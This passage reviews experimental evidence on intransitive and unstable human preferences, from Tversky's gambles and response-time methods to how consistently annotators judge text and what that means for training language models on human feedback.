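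Tversky tested 18 Harvard undergraduates in a preliminary session and kept the eight who showed this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of the eight compared every pair of gambles 20 times. One of them chose the larger prize in 75 to 85 percent of choices between neighbours, but chose the 11/24 chance of $4.00 over the 7/24 chance of $5.00 in 85 percent of trials. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, and Tversky found the violations statistically significant for five. He reported similar results for choices between hypothetical college applicants, again after selecting participants and tailoring the options to them.

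In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that Tversky had used the wrong statistical test. He had compared his results with a chi-square distribution, which assumes that the best-fitting probabilities lie well inside the range the hypothesis allows. But weak stochastic transitivity consists of inequalities, and when the data violate them, the best-fitting probabilities lie on the boundary of that range. As Regenwetter and colleagues recount, only one of Tversky's violations remained significant with the correct distribution. A Bayesian reanalysis in 2005 again supported Tversky's conclusion, though it did not include mixtures of rankings.

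Regenwetter and colleagues tested the triangle inequality instead. For up to five options, it is the only restriction that a mixture of strict rankings places on pairwise choices. Six of Tversky's eight participants violated it at least once, but only one did so significantly. The participant described above violated both conditions on the gambles with chances of 7/24, 9/24 and 11/24. The frequencies around the cycle were 0.70, 0.60 and 0.85, which add up to 2.15, while the triangle inequality allows at most 2. But with only 20 answers per pair, the standard error of the total is about 0.17, so the excess could easily be due to chance.

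The researchers then ran their own experiment with 18 unscreened students. They used Tversky's gambles with prizes adjusted for inflation, a second set with equal expected values, and a third with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Each student answered every question 20 times. Of the 54 tests, one for each student and set, two were significant at the 5 percent level, and both came from the same student. Chance alone would produce two or three significant results.

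Counting cycles alone would not have singled out that student, because people who are nearly indifferent produce many cycles by chance. In the two sets where the student's choices were significantly intransitive, there were 29 and 46 cycles among 200 triples of answers. Other students had as many as 55 in a set without significantly violating the triangle inequality.

To check whether their test could detect violations, Regenwetter and colleagues simulated data from 1,000 randomly drawn sets of choice probabilities that break the inequality. The test rejected the mixture model 77 percent of the time. But randomly drawn probabilities are often highly inconsistent, so the test may be much less likely to detect a person who usually has a stable ranking but occasionally has cyclic preferences.

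### Cycles that the frequencies conceal

Experiments may produce few cycles because people differ, and a given set of lotteries produces a cycle in only a few of them. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, addressed this by fitting the lotteries to each participant. They started from regret theory, in which people compare what two lotteries would pay in each possible outcome and give extra weight to large differences. They measured these weights for 54 students, then offered each student lotteries that should have produced a cycle according to the theory. Few cycles appeared, and prospect theory, which is transitive, predicted the choices better than regret theory did.

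Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, found more cycles using a different principle. Each of their lotteries had three equally likely prizes. In one set, X paid £15, £15 or £3, Y always paid £10, and Z paid £27, £5 or £5. If the lotteries are drawn independently, X pays more than Y two thirds of the time, Y pays more than Z two thirds of the time, and Z pays more than X five ninths of the time. A person who always chooses the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

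The researchers asked 100 people to answer 33 questions twice each, and found that a cycle can be the most common pattern of preference among such lotteries. However, Birnbaum's 2020 reanalysis estimated that 11 percent of preference patterns were cycles in the direction this rule predicts and 18 percent were cycles in the opposite direction. The evidence of cycles was statistically significant in four of the 11 sets of lotteries.

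With only two answers per question, it was unclear whether a few people had cyclic preferences consistently or many people had them occasionally. For his 2021 paper, Birnbaum gave the four sets that had produced the most cycles to 24 undergraduates in 30 short online sessions. Each session included every question twice, with the positions of the two lotteries swapped, so each person answered each question 60 times. He excluded two people whose answers were close to random.

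Birnbaum assumed that preferences could change between sessions but not within one. Under this assumption, if a person gives two different answers to the same question within a session, one must be an error. For an error rate of e, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so a person whose answers differ 18 percent of the time has an error rate of 10 percent. Once an analyst has estimated the error rates, they can use the patterns of answers to all three questions in a set to infer how often the underlying preferences were cyclic.

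Seven of the 22 remaining people had cyclic preferences at least part of the time, at estimated rates from 8 to 95 percent. Across all participants, cycles made up 14 percent of preference patterns, and for 20 of the 22 the most common pattern was transitive.

The clearest evidence of intransitive choice comes from one participant, who gave the same cycle of answers on 110 out of 120 occasions in two of the four sets. If this person always had a transitive ranking, even a changing one, and erred on each question less than half the time, we would expect the cycle on fewer than half of the occasions.

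Another participant gave varied answers for 21 sessions, then switched to cyclic answers in all four sets and gave them every time in the last eight sessions. Over the whole experiment, the frequencies around the cycle in one set were 0.45 for X over Y, 1.00 for Y over Z and 0.33 for Z over X. These satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality, so an analyst who saw only the frequencies would have missed the cycle. This participant's answers failed a statistical test of Birnbaum's model, but the long run of identical cycles is visible in the raw data.

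### What response times can reveal

Many experiments record what a person chose and how long the choice took. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses these times to identify preferences without assuming that the preferences are transitive or that the noise has a particular distribution.

The model gives each pair of options a strength of preference v(x, y), which is positive if the person prefers x and negative if she prefers y. If she has a utility function u, then v(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), which rules out cycles. The model does not require v to have this form, so it also allows cycles. On each occasion, the model adds random noise with an average of zero to v(x, y), and the person picks x if the result is positive. The model also assumes that easier choices are faster, so the further the result is from zero, the less time the choice takes.

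Choice frequencies alone may not reveal v(x, y), because the noise can be lopsided. Suppose a woman favours x with strength 1 on 60 percent of occasions and y with strength 2 on the other 40 percent. She picks x more often, but her average strength in favour of x is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so in this model she prefers y. This could be detected from her response times, since she picks y faster than she picks x.

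Let Q(x, t) be the probability that she picks x and does so within time t, and let Q(y, t) be the corresponding probability for y. According to the theorem, her choices and response times reveal that she prefers x if

Q(x, t) ≥ Q(y, t) for every t.

For every deadline t, she must pick x before t at least as often as she picks y before t. The preference is strict if, for at least one t, she picks x before t more often than y.

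The proof converts time into strength. A choice made before a given deadline is one where the strength exceeds some threshold s. If the inequality holds for every deadline, then for every threshold, the strength exceeds s in favour of x at least as often as it exceeds s in favour of y. The average strength is the difference between these two probabilities, added up over all thresholds:

average strength = ∫₀^∞ [P(strength > s) − P(strength < −s)] ds.

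The average therefore can't be negative, and since the noise averages to zero, neither can v(x, y).

The example of the academic with three meeting places shows how this method distinguishes changing rankings from cyclic preferences. Suppose her first, second and third choices each day have utilities of 2, 1 and 0. She prefers A to B by 1 on Mondays and Fridays, and B to A by 2 on Wednesdays. She picks A twice as often but picks B faster, so the inequality fails for a short enough deadline. More generally, her average differences in utility around the cycle must add up to zero, so they can't all be positive.

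Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the theorem to two earlier experiments on transitivity, one by Davis-Stober and colleagues from 2015 and one by Kalenscher and colleagues from 2010. Participant 27 in the 2010 experiment made these choices, 20 times each:

| Preferred lottery | Alternative | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| 41% chance of $400 | 38% chance of $425 | 65% |
| 38% chance of $425 | 35% chance of $450 | 90% |
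| 35% chance of $450 | 41% chance of $400 | 60% |

The inequality held at every response time for all three pairs, so the researchers classified the cycle as a revealed violation of transitivity. Participant 26 also broke weak stochastic transitivity, with choice frequencies of 55, 80 and 60 percent around another cycle. But the inequality failed at some response times for the last pair, so that cycle was inconclusive.

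The results for the two datasets, averaged over participants, were:

| | 2015 experiment | 2010 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 | 30 |
| Potential cycles that broke weak stochastic transitivity | 20.6% | 15.4% |
| Potential cycles with every preference revealed | 20.8% | 54.3% |
| Share of those that were violations of transitivity | 19.2% | 13.8% |
| Share of weak stochastic transitivity violations that the method confirmed | 19.2% | 39.6% |

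The confirmed violations are about 4 percent of all potential cycles in the 2015 experiment and 6 to 8 percent in the 2010 experiment. The remaining violations of weak stochastic transitivity may come from noise or from cyclic preferences that the method failed to confirm. The true share of cyclic preferences is therefore at least as large as the confirmed share, if the method's assumptions hold and the estimates are accurate.

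### If response times reflect something else

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that no model of transitive preferences with noise can explain the violations they confirmed. One reason is that the theorem applies to exact choice frequencies and response-time distributions, which they had to estimate from only 20 answers per pair in the 2010 experiment and at most 48 in the 2015 experiment. They counted a preference as revealed whenever the estimated curves satisfied the inequality, without a margin for sampling error. Someone who is indifferent between two lotteries has about a one-in-four chance of picking a given one at least 12 times out of 20. Participant 27 chose the $450 lottery over the $400 one, the preference that completes the cycle, 12 times out of 20, or 60 percent of the time.

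The other difficulty is that the theorem assumes faster choices reflect stronger preferences. It compares two options within a pair, so it doesn't matter if some people are slower than others or some pairs take longer to read. The problem arises when something other than strength of preference makes people choose one option in a pair faster than the other. For example, a participant might sometimes look at the prizes first and quickly pick the larger one, but at other times study the odds and slowly pick the better chance. The fast choices would then count as strong preferences for the larger prize, although they only reflect where she looked first.

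If response speed were unrelated to strength of preference, response times would have the same distribution whichever option the person picked. The inequality would then hold at every deadline exactly when p(x, y) ≥ p(y, x), so the method would be no better than a test of weak stochastic transitivity. It would classify the academic's changing but transitive rankings as a cyclic preference.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues defend the link by citing more than a century of experiments in which people take longer over harder choices. They also prove that their condition identifies the preferred option if choices follow the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological model in which evidence accumulates randomly until it reaches a threshold. To check for lapses of attention, they compared the first and second halves of sessions and found no significant difference in the rate of violations. They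 argue that distraction would slow people down, which should make the inequality fail rather than create false cycles.

These are good reasons to expect response times to carry some information about strength of preference. But the theorem assumes more than that easier choices are faster on average, and distraction isn't the only thing that affects speed. Birnbaum's participant who gave the same cycle 110 times out of 120 is stronger evidence that cyclic preferences exist, because that case doesn't depend on response times. The response-time results suggest that more than a handful of unusual people have such preferences, though how common they are remains uncertain.

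### From lotteries to ordinary comparisons

Researchers chose the options in most of these experiments because they might produce cycles. Tversky wrote that he was not asking whether human preferences are transitive in general. He also found that small changes to the lotteries made cycles much less common. Among 36 further students, 13 showed the cyclic pattern in a short test with the original lotteries. Only six did when he doubled the differences in the chance of winning, and eight did when he reduced the differences between prizes. A rate of 15 or 20 percent for such lotteries is therefore a poor estimate of how often cycles occur among options that were not chosen to produce them.

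But the likely cause of the cycles could also operate outside the laboratory. Tversky describes a man who intends to buy the basic model of a car for $2,089. The salesman offers power steering, then a radio, then power brakes, and each seems worth its modest price. The man ends up with a car costing $2,593, then realises he would rather have the basic model than pay $504 for the extras. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that this kind of cycle was the most common in their data. People repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for slightly better odds, but preferred the first gamble when they compared it directly with the last.

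Tversky also proved that people can form intransitive preferences when they compare options one attribute at a time and add up the advantages. With three or more attributes, this procedure guarantees transitive preferences only if each advantage counts in exact proportion to its size. If people ignore small differences, or give large ones extra weight, some set of options will produce a cycle. The proof does not show how often people encounter such a set. Cycles should be more likely when options differ in small steps, each better in one respect and worse in another, than when one option is better in nearly every respect.

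Annotators who help train language models compare responses that can differ in accuracy, length, tone and much else, so their preferences can also form cycles. To measure how often this happens, researchers need the same person to judge all three pairs among three responses, preferably several times. Large preference datasets don't necessarily include such judgments. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) presents 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions but does not report a cycle rate for people.

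Most of the data could not have revealed intransitive preferences. More than nine tenths of the comparisons come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the dataset's compilers inferred preferences from votes. They treated one answer as preferred to another if it had a higher score even though it was posted later. Since each answer has a single score, preferences inferred this way are always transitive, whatever the voters think.

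Jahan and colleagues report cycle rates for three older language models acting as judges: 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama 4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini 2.5. These rates measure the models' consistency, not how often human annotators contradict themselves.

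## Whether judgments stay stable across repetition, wording and menu

Besides transitivity, the theorems assume that a person's answer to a question depends on the options, not on when or how somebody asks. She may make random errors, but the function behind her answers must stay the same if an experimenter repeats the question a week later, rewords it, adds a third option, or asks for a price instead of a choice. If the function changes, data collected under one set of conditions may not identify what she would want under another.

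### Asking the same question twice

Researchers who collect human judgments of text seldom check whether people give the same answer when asked again. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers in computational linguistics and found 56 that reported such a check. They then asked 16 people to label 200 short texts, for example as offensive or not, and to label them again two weeks later. People repeated their first answer 74 percent of the time, while two different people agreed 67 percent of the time. They had picked texts on which earlier annotators disagreed, so people are probably more consistent on ordinary texts.

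Comparisons of chatbot responses are closer to the data that reward models learn from. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer drew on personal details about them. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons three days later and favoured the same answer in 51, or 68 percent. The rate was 74 percent when they had first called an answer "much" better and 59 percent when they had called it "slightly" better. Some changes were not reversals, because people could also rate the answers as about the same the second time.

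A noisy-choice model predicts this pattern. If we ignore ties and a person's errors are independent, as in Birnbaum's model, a match rate of 68 percent implies an error rate of 20 percent. The match rates for "much" and "slightly" imply error rates of about 15 and 29 percent. So a third of her picks can change while her scores stay fixed. Under the Bradley-Terry model, picks should change most often when the scores are close.

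Some judgments are steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were, then rated the same pairs again after a delay and in reverse order. Their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average on a five-point scale. But these ratings measured similarity, and a person can see clearly how two responses differ without knowing which one she prefers.

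Disagreement between people doesn't refute a noisy-choice model either. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4 percent of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8 percent of the pairs. If all the experts shared one ranking of the reports and each picked the better report 83 percent of the time, two of them would agree about 72 percent of the time, close to the observed rate.

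In this example, the majority of three experts would pick the better report 92 percent of the time. A perfect model could therefore match the majority far more often than two experts match each other, and could exceed the 71.4 percent that Lv and colleagues treat as a practical upper limit on how well a model can predict the experts' verdicts. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports a real case in which two people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive only 56 percent of the time, but a language model matched the majority 72 percent of the time.

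The same agreement rate could come from experts with settled but opposing tastes. Saravanan and colleagues pointed out that researchers can tell the two cases apart by asking the same people again.

Averages over many people can be very stable even when individuals' judgments are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected comparisons of different ways to place an advertisement in a chatbot's response, split the data at random, and estimated average preferences from each half. The reliability was about 0.97, which is good evidence that random errors cancel out. But everyone saw the same interface and instructions, so any bias these caused would appear in both halves. Evidence against a single underlying function has to come from changing something that shouldn't matter and finding that answers shift in a consistent direction.

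### Answers without a settled preference

Random error presupposes a preference that the person sometimes fails to express. Social scientists have long doubted that people always have one. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some policy questions correlated only weakly with their own answers at other times. He concluded that many had no opinion and had answered anyway, giving what researchers call non-attitudes. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever considerations come to mind, and these may differ the next time.

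Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply both ideas to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train language models on human judgments. They write an annotator's answer as r(x, c), where x is the item and c is the conditions, such as wording, order and timing. Developers usually observe one answer under one set of conditions and treat it as measuring a preference that depends only on x. If the annotator has a non-attitude, there is no preference to identify. If the preference is constructed, it also depends on c, so the answer carries some information but may not hold under new conditions.

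Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable judgments in two datasets. In PRISM, people talked to language models and rated the responses on a scale up to 100. In PluriHarms, compiled by Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Few of these people had rated the same item twice, so the researchers searched for similar prompts. They converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how closely two embeddings pointed in the same direction. Identical prompts score 1 on this measure. The cutoff for a similar pair was 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms.

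They counted a person as inconsistent on a pair if her two ratings differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the differences within a person's ratings. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 percent) were inconsistent.

The PRISM figure is hard to interpret because only the prompts had to be similar. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. In the other 71, people rated different responses differently, which need not mean their preferences were unstable. When the researchers used a wider pool of 43,933 pairs, the inconsistency rate rose to 54.9 percent. It stayed between 54 and 55 percent whether they required loosely similar prompts or identical ones. If unstable preferences were the main cause, the rate should have fallen as the prompts became more alike, so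 most of the inconsistency probably reflects differences between the responses.

A stricter search, limited to the same prompt and the same response from the same model, left 44 inconsistent cases. In one, a person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified this and 24 other cases as non-attitudes. They attributed 14 to constructed preferences. In one of these, a person gave ratings of 87 and 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which can seem either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like carelessness or confusion, and one looked like a real but unsettled view.

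These cases show that people's ratings of identical text can vary widely, but not how often they do, because the researchers classified only the inconsistent cases. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the text. That criterion nearly guarantees that greetings and similar content will be classified as non-attitudes, as all 18 such cases were.

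Ratings may also be less stable than comparisons. If someone rates two responses 80 and 60 on Monday, then 60 and 40 on Friday, both ratings have fallen by 20 points, but she still prefers the first response.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested comparisons more directly, using a method psychologists had earlier used with photographs of faces. Fifty people picked the better of two chatbot responses and then explained their choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the rejected response as the one they had picked. People noticed only 9 percent of the swaps, and some praised features that only the rejected response had. This is strong evidence that people can invent their stated reasons after the fact. It is weaker evidence about the choices themselves, because the swap came afterwards and someone who forgets which response she picked could still pick it again.

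### Changing the wording

The similar prompts in PluriHarms came from just seven pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the two prompts differed in harmfulness in four of these pairs, which account for 392 of the 673 pairs of ratings. A careful person might well rate such prompts more than 15 points apart. Similarity is an especially poor guide to equivalence in this dataset because Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept up to two of them. Two similar prompts may therefore be versions that Li and colleagues wanted people to rate differently.

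The remaining three pairs make the same request in different words, in the researchers' judgment. They provide 281 pairs of ratings, of which 16.7 percent differed by more than 30 points:

| Request | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
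| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

One person rated the two reactor prompts 100 and 0, but large differences like this don't by themselves show that wording matters. For the app, more than a fifth of people changed their rating by over 30 points, yet the average rating changed by only about 1 point, as it would if people answered erratically. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so we can't know how many of these changes would have occurred without rewording.

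Only the reactor prompts show a large shift in one direction. Whether that shift is a mistake depends on whether the prompts are equivalent, and one researcher judged that they were. The first prompt mentions "ignoring alarms" and the second mentions suppressing automatic shutdown, and a reasonable person might find one more worrying than the other. The researchers also surveyed 15 people about two pairs of reworded prompts and found a statistically significant shift for one pair.

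### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. For this analysis, they measured inconsistency differently. They sorted the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in random groups of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across themes.

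To see the effect on verdicts, they repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote, splitting ratings at 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. These add up to 28 of the 150 prompts, or 18.7 percent, so the published figure seems to combine the two. If so, removing the less consistent half changed about 11 percent of verdicts.

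The ratio is also a doubtful measure of instability. A theme like self-harm includes both requests for help and requests for dangerous instructions. Someone who distinguishes between them will give widely varying ratings, and so will look less consistent than someone who rates everything on the subject at 90. This might explain why the "consistent" half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average.

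That weakness affects the paper's reply to one of the main objections, that a richer noise model could account for the inconsistencies, for instance by giving each annotator and each item its own error rate. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the errors aren't symmetric, because inconsistent annotators are more lenient. Their evidence for this is the ratio. Even if these annotators are more lenient, a noise model could include a term for each annotator's leniency.

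Their other answer is more convincing. Non-attitudes should be discarded, whereas constructed preferences need better questions, and a single error rate doesn't show which remedy a given answer needs. Adding parameters can't provide that information when there is only one answer per question. They accept, though, that if someone picks A over B in 75 percent of contexts, it may be reasonable to train on this as a weak preference.

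Inattention explains some inconsistent ratings. One person gave a rating of 47 to a response that merely repeated the prompt, and a rating of 1 to the same response on another occasion. But Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, and varied with the content and wording of the prompts. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so developers couldn't easily screen for it in advance. Whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model remains untested, as the researchers acknowledge.

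### Adding an option to the menu

The second, identical cup of tea that is a problem for Luce's choice axiom is an example of the similarity effect, in which a new option takes most of its share from the option it resembles. In the best-known version, a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time. If the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, she will presumably still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. The odds that she drives rather than takes the red bus then double, which violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

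Random utility models can represent the commuter's choices by assuming that she ranks the car above both buses on half of all days and below both on the other half, with the order of the buses left to chance.

Adding an option can also make people more likely to choose a similar one. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky offered people a choice between $6 and an elegant pen, and 36 percent chose the pen. For another group, they added a second, clearly less attractive pen. Only 2 percent chose it, but the share choosing the elegant pen rose to 46 percent, and the share choosing the money fell from 64 to 52 percent. This is the attraction effect, and the inferior option is called a decoy. The odds of choosing the money over the elegant pen fell from about 1.8 to 1.1, which again violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

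These percentages also conflict with random utility, under which adding an option can never make another more popular. A milder attraction effect would violate only the independence condition. If the second pen had taken 10 percentage points from the money and none from the elegant pen, the odds of choosing the elegant pen over the money would have changed, but some mixture of rankings would still have fitted the data.

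The experiment had only about a hundred people in each group, so a rise of ten points is roughly one and a half standard errors and could be due to chance. Many later studies found the same effect, even in honeybees and slime moulds, but results with consumers are mixed. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found that it may occur only for products described entirely by numbers, such as a toaster oven with a durability of 7.2. The effect typically disappeared when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room.

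Joel Huber, who first reported the effect with two colleagues in 1982, responded with a list of conditions that can suppress it. Rath and colleagues' summary of the list includes cases where people already strongly prefer one of the original options or do not notice that the decoy is inferior. Other researchers have reversed the effect just by rearranging the display. The results with drinks and photographs give reason to doubt that the effect is strong for chatbot responses, which people read rather than compare as numbers.

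Pairwise comparisons can't reveal either effect, because each pair of options appears in only one menu. Suppose the commuter picks each option half the time when offered any two of the car, the red bus and the blue bus. These frequencies fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, with equal scores for all three. Luce's formula then predicts that she will drive a third of the time when all three are available, but she drives half the time. Pairwise data can provide indirect evidence against Luce's axiom by violating the rule that the odds multiply, but even a perfect fit to that rule can't establish that the axiom holds for larger menus.

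Menu effects can also enter pairwise datasets unnoticed. For InstructGPT, a language model released in 2022, OpenAI had people rank between four and nine responses at a time, then trained a reward model on all the pairs in each ranking. If a response had ranked higher because a similar but worse one appeared beside it, the pairwise records would not have shown it.

### Choosing and pricing

Different ways of asking what someone prefers can produce opposite answers. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered students pairs of bets with nearly equal expected values. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. The students chose one bet from each pair and later stated the lowest price they would accept to sell each bet. Of 173 students,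 127 set a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

In a preference reversal, a person chooses the safer of two bets but sets a higher selling price on the riskier one. No single utility function can account for both. If a student would sell the riskier bet for $5 and the safer one for $4, the riskier bet should have the higher utility, so she should choose it. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that careful experiments with real payments would eliminate the effect, but when they ran such experiments in 1979, it persisted.

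Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1990 that intransitive preferences seldom cause reversals, even though a reversal looks like a cycle. The student prefers the safer bet to the riskier one, but she prices the riskier bet at $5 and the safer one at $4. To find the cause, the researchers also had people choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. Only about a tenth of the reversals were real cycles. In about two thirds, people had overpriced the riskier bet, asking for more than the sum they would accept in a direct choice. Their choices were consistent with one another but not with their prices. An analyst with unlimited data on a person's choices and another with unlimited data on the same person's prices could therefore each recover a utility function, and the two functions would rank the bets in opposite orders.

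Developers must similarly choose between asking for ratings and asking for comparisons. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, cite earlier work in which people's ratings and rankings of responses implied inconsistent preferences. In their own experiment, which used four language models as judges, they rewrote the losing response in each pair to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering, without improving its substance. The verdict changed in about 35 percent of cases when the models compared the responses directly, but in only 9 percent when they scored each one separately. The judges were open models released in 2024, so the percentages don't carry over to people or newer models.

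Preference reversals also matter for Whitfill and Slocum's proposal to ask annotators what they would pay for a better response. Prices and choices may rank the same responses differently, and a theorem about either kind of data can't establish which ranking to trust. Stated payments did better than choices in their experiment, so prices aren't necessarily the less reliable measure.

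## Whether people regard their violations as mistakes

Someone may break an axiom by mistake or on purpose. If it was a mistake she would correct, a utility function may still describe what she wants, and the task is to recover it from data that contain errors. If she understands the axiom and rejects it, the function the theorem is supposed to identify may not exist. The loss depends on the axiom. A person who rejects independence may still rank all lotteries, although no expected utility function reproduces the ranking, while a person who rejects transitivity may have no ranking to recover.

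The dispute goes back to a 1952 symposium in Paris, where Allais put the two hypothetical choices in his paradox to the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage later set them out as lotteries with 100 tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

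Savage chose A over B and D over C, which violated his own theory. He then noticed that A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, as do C and D. On the other 11 tickets, A is identical to C and B to D, so anyone who picks A should also pick C. This is Savage's sure-thing principle, his counterpart to the independence axiom. He switched to C and wrote in 1954, "I have corrected an error," in a passage that *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) quotes.

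Allais thought Savage's first answers were reasonable, because A offers certainty and C does not. Mongin (2019) emphasises in *The Allais paradox* that Allais meant his example as an argument about "the rational man", not the "real man". He was claiming that a sensible person could violate the axiom, not only that many people do.

### Arguing with people about their choices

In 1968 the decision theorist Kenneth MacCrimmon gave people choices designed to produce violations, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their answers. According to *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026), this early work suggested that people want to correct violations of transitivity. But an experimenter who explains an axiom face to face may also pressure people to agree with it.

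In 1974, Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem, showed each of them a written argument for the position they had not taken, and asked them to choose again. The most common response was still to violate the axiom. The sample was small, and no money was at stake.

Humphrey and Kruse repeated the test in 2024 with 147 people and paid them according to their choices. Of the 60 who had violated the sure-thing principle, 32 began to obey it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had obeyed it, 33 began to violate it after reading Allais's. The number of violators therefore hardly changed, rising from 60 to 61.

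The kind of violation did change. At first, violations split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern (A and D) and its reverse (B and C). Afterwards, 50 people showed Allais's pattern and only 11 the reverse. Nobody had offered an argument for the reverse pattern, and most people who started with it gave it up, which suggests that those violations were slips. Allais's pattern was much more likely to persist after reflection, though some people may have adopted it only because they had just read an argument for it. Humphrey and Kruse reported further evidence in 2025 that violations persist after such arguments.

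### Letting people choose their own axioms

Nielsen and Rehbeck wanted people to judge the axioms before being told they had broken one. They presented each axiom to 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, as a rule that could choose for them. If someone adopted the transitivity rule and picked A over B and B over C, the rule would choose A over C for her. If she declined the rule, she would make that choice herself. Any decision could determine her payment, so she had a reason to adopt only rules she agreed with.

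The six axioms were transitivity, independence, independence of irrelevant alternatives, stochastic dominance, branch independence and consistency. Independence of irrelevant alternatives, applied here to single choices rather than odds, requires someone who picks A from A, B and C to also pick A from A and B. Stochastic dominance requires choosing one lottery over another if it gives at least as good a chance of exceeding every amount. Branch independence says that changing a prize two lotteries share, as Allais's problem does, should not change the choice. Consistency requires the same answer when a question is repeated. To detect people who would adopt any rule, the researchers added the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that picks C over A when someone prefers A to B and B to C.

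People adopted the axioms about 85 percent of the time and their opposites about 10 percent of the time. They then chose among lotteries that earlier researchers had used to produce violations. People who had adopted an axiom violated it in 30 percent of the relevant choices, compared with 24 percent for those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the last stage, people saw each rule they had adopted beside the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing:

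| Axiom | People who adopted it | Violations where they changed their choices to fit | Violations where they dropped the axiom | Violations they left alone | Choices changed to fit the opposite rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 78% | 2% | 19% | 14% of 42 |
| Stochastic dominance | 90% | 29% | 21% | 49% | 44% of 16 |
| Transitivity | 83% | 66% | 5% | 17% | 0% of 22 |
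| Independence | 83% | 34% | 16% | 47% | 24% of 29 |
| Branch independence | 82% | 55% | 0% | 41% | 25% of 8 |
| Consistency | 85% | 79% | 0% | 13% | 43% of 7 |

Across all 468 violations of the axioms, people changed their choices to satisfy the axiom in 47 percent of cases, dropped the axiom in 13 percent and left the conflict unresolved in 37 percent. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. They suspect that tiredness explains some of the unresolved conflicts. In a second version, where declining an axiom cost $1, people left 33 percent of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity and 65 percent at their last.

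Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data and found large differences between axioms that don't appear in the overall figures. They weighted each person equally, regardless of how often that person had broken an axiom, and tested whether people corrected violations of the axiom more often than violations of its opposite. The difference was statistically significant only for transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

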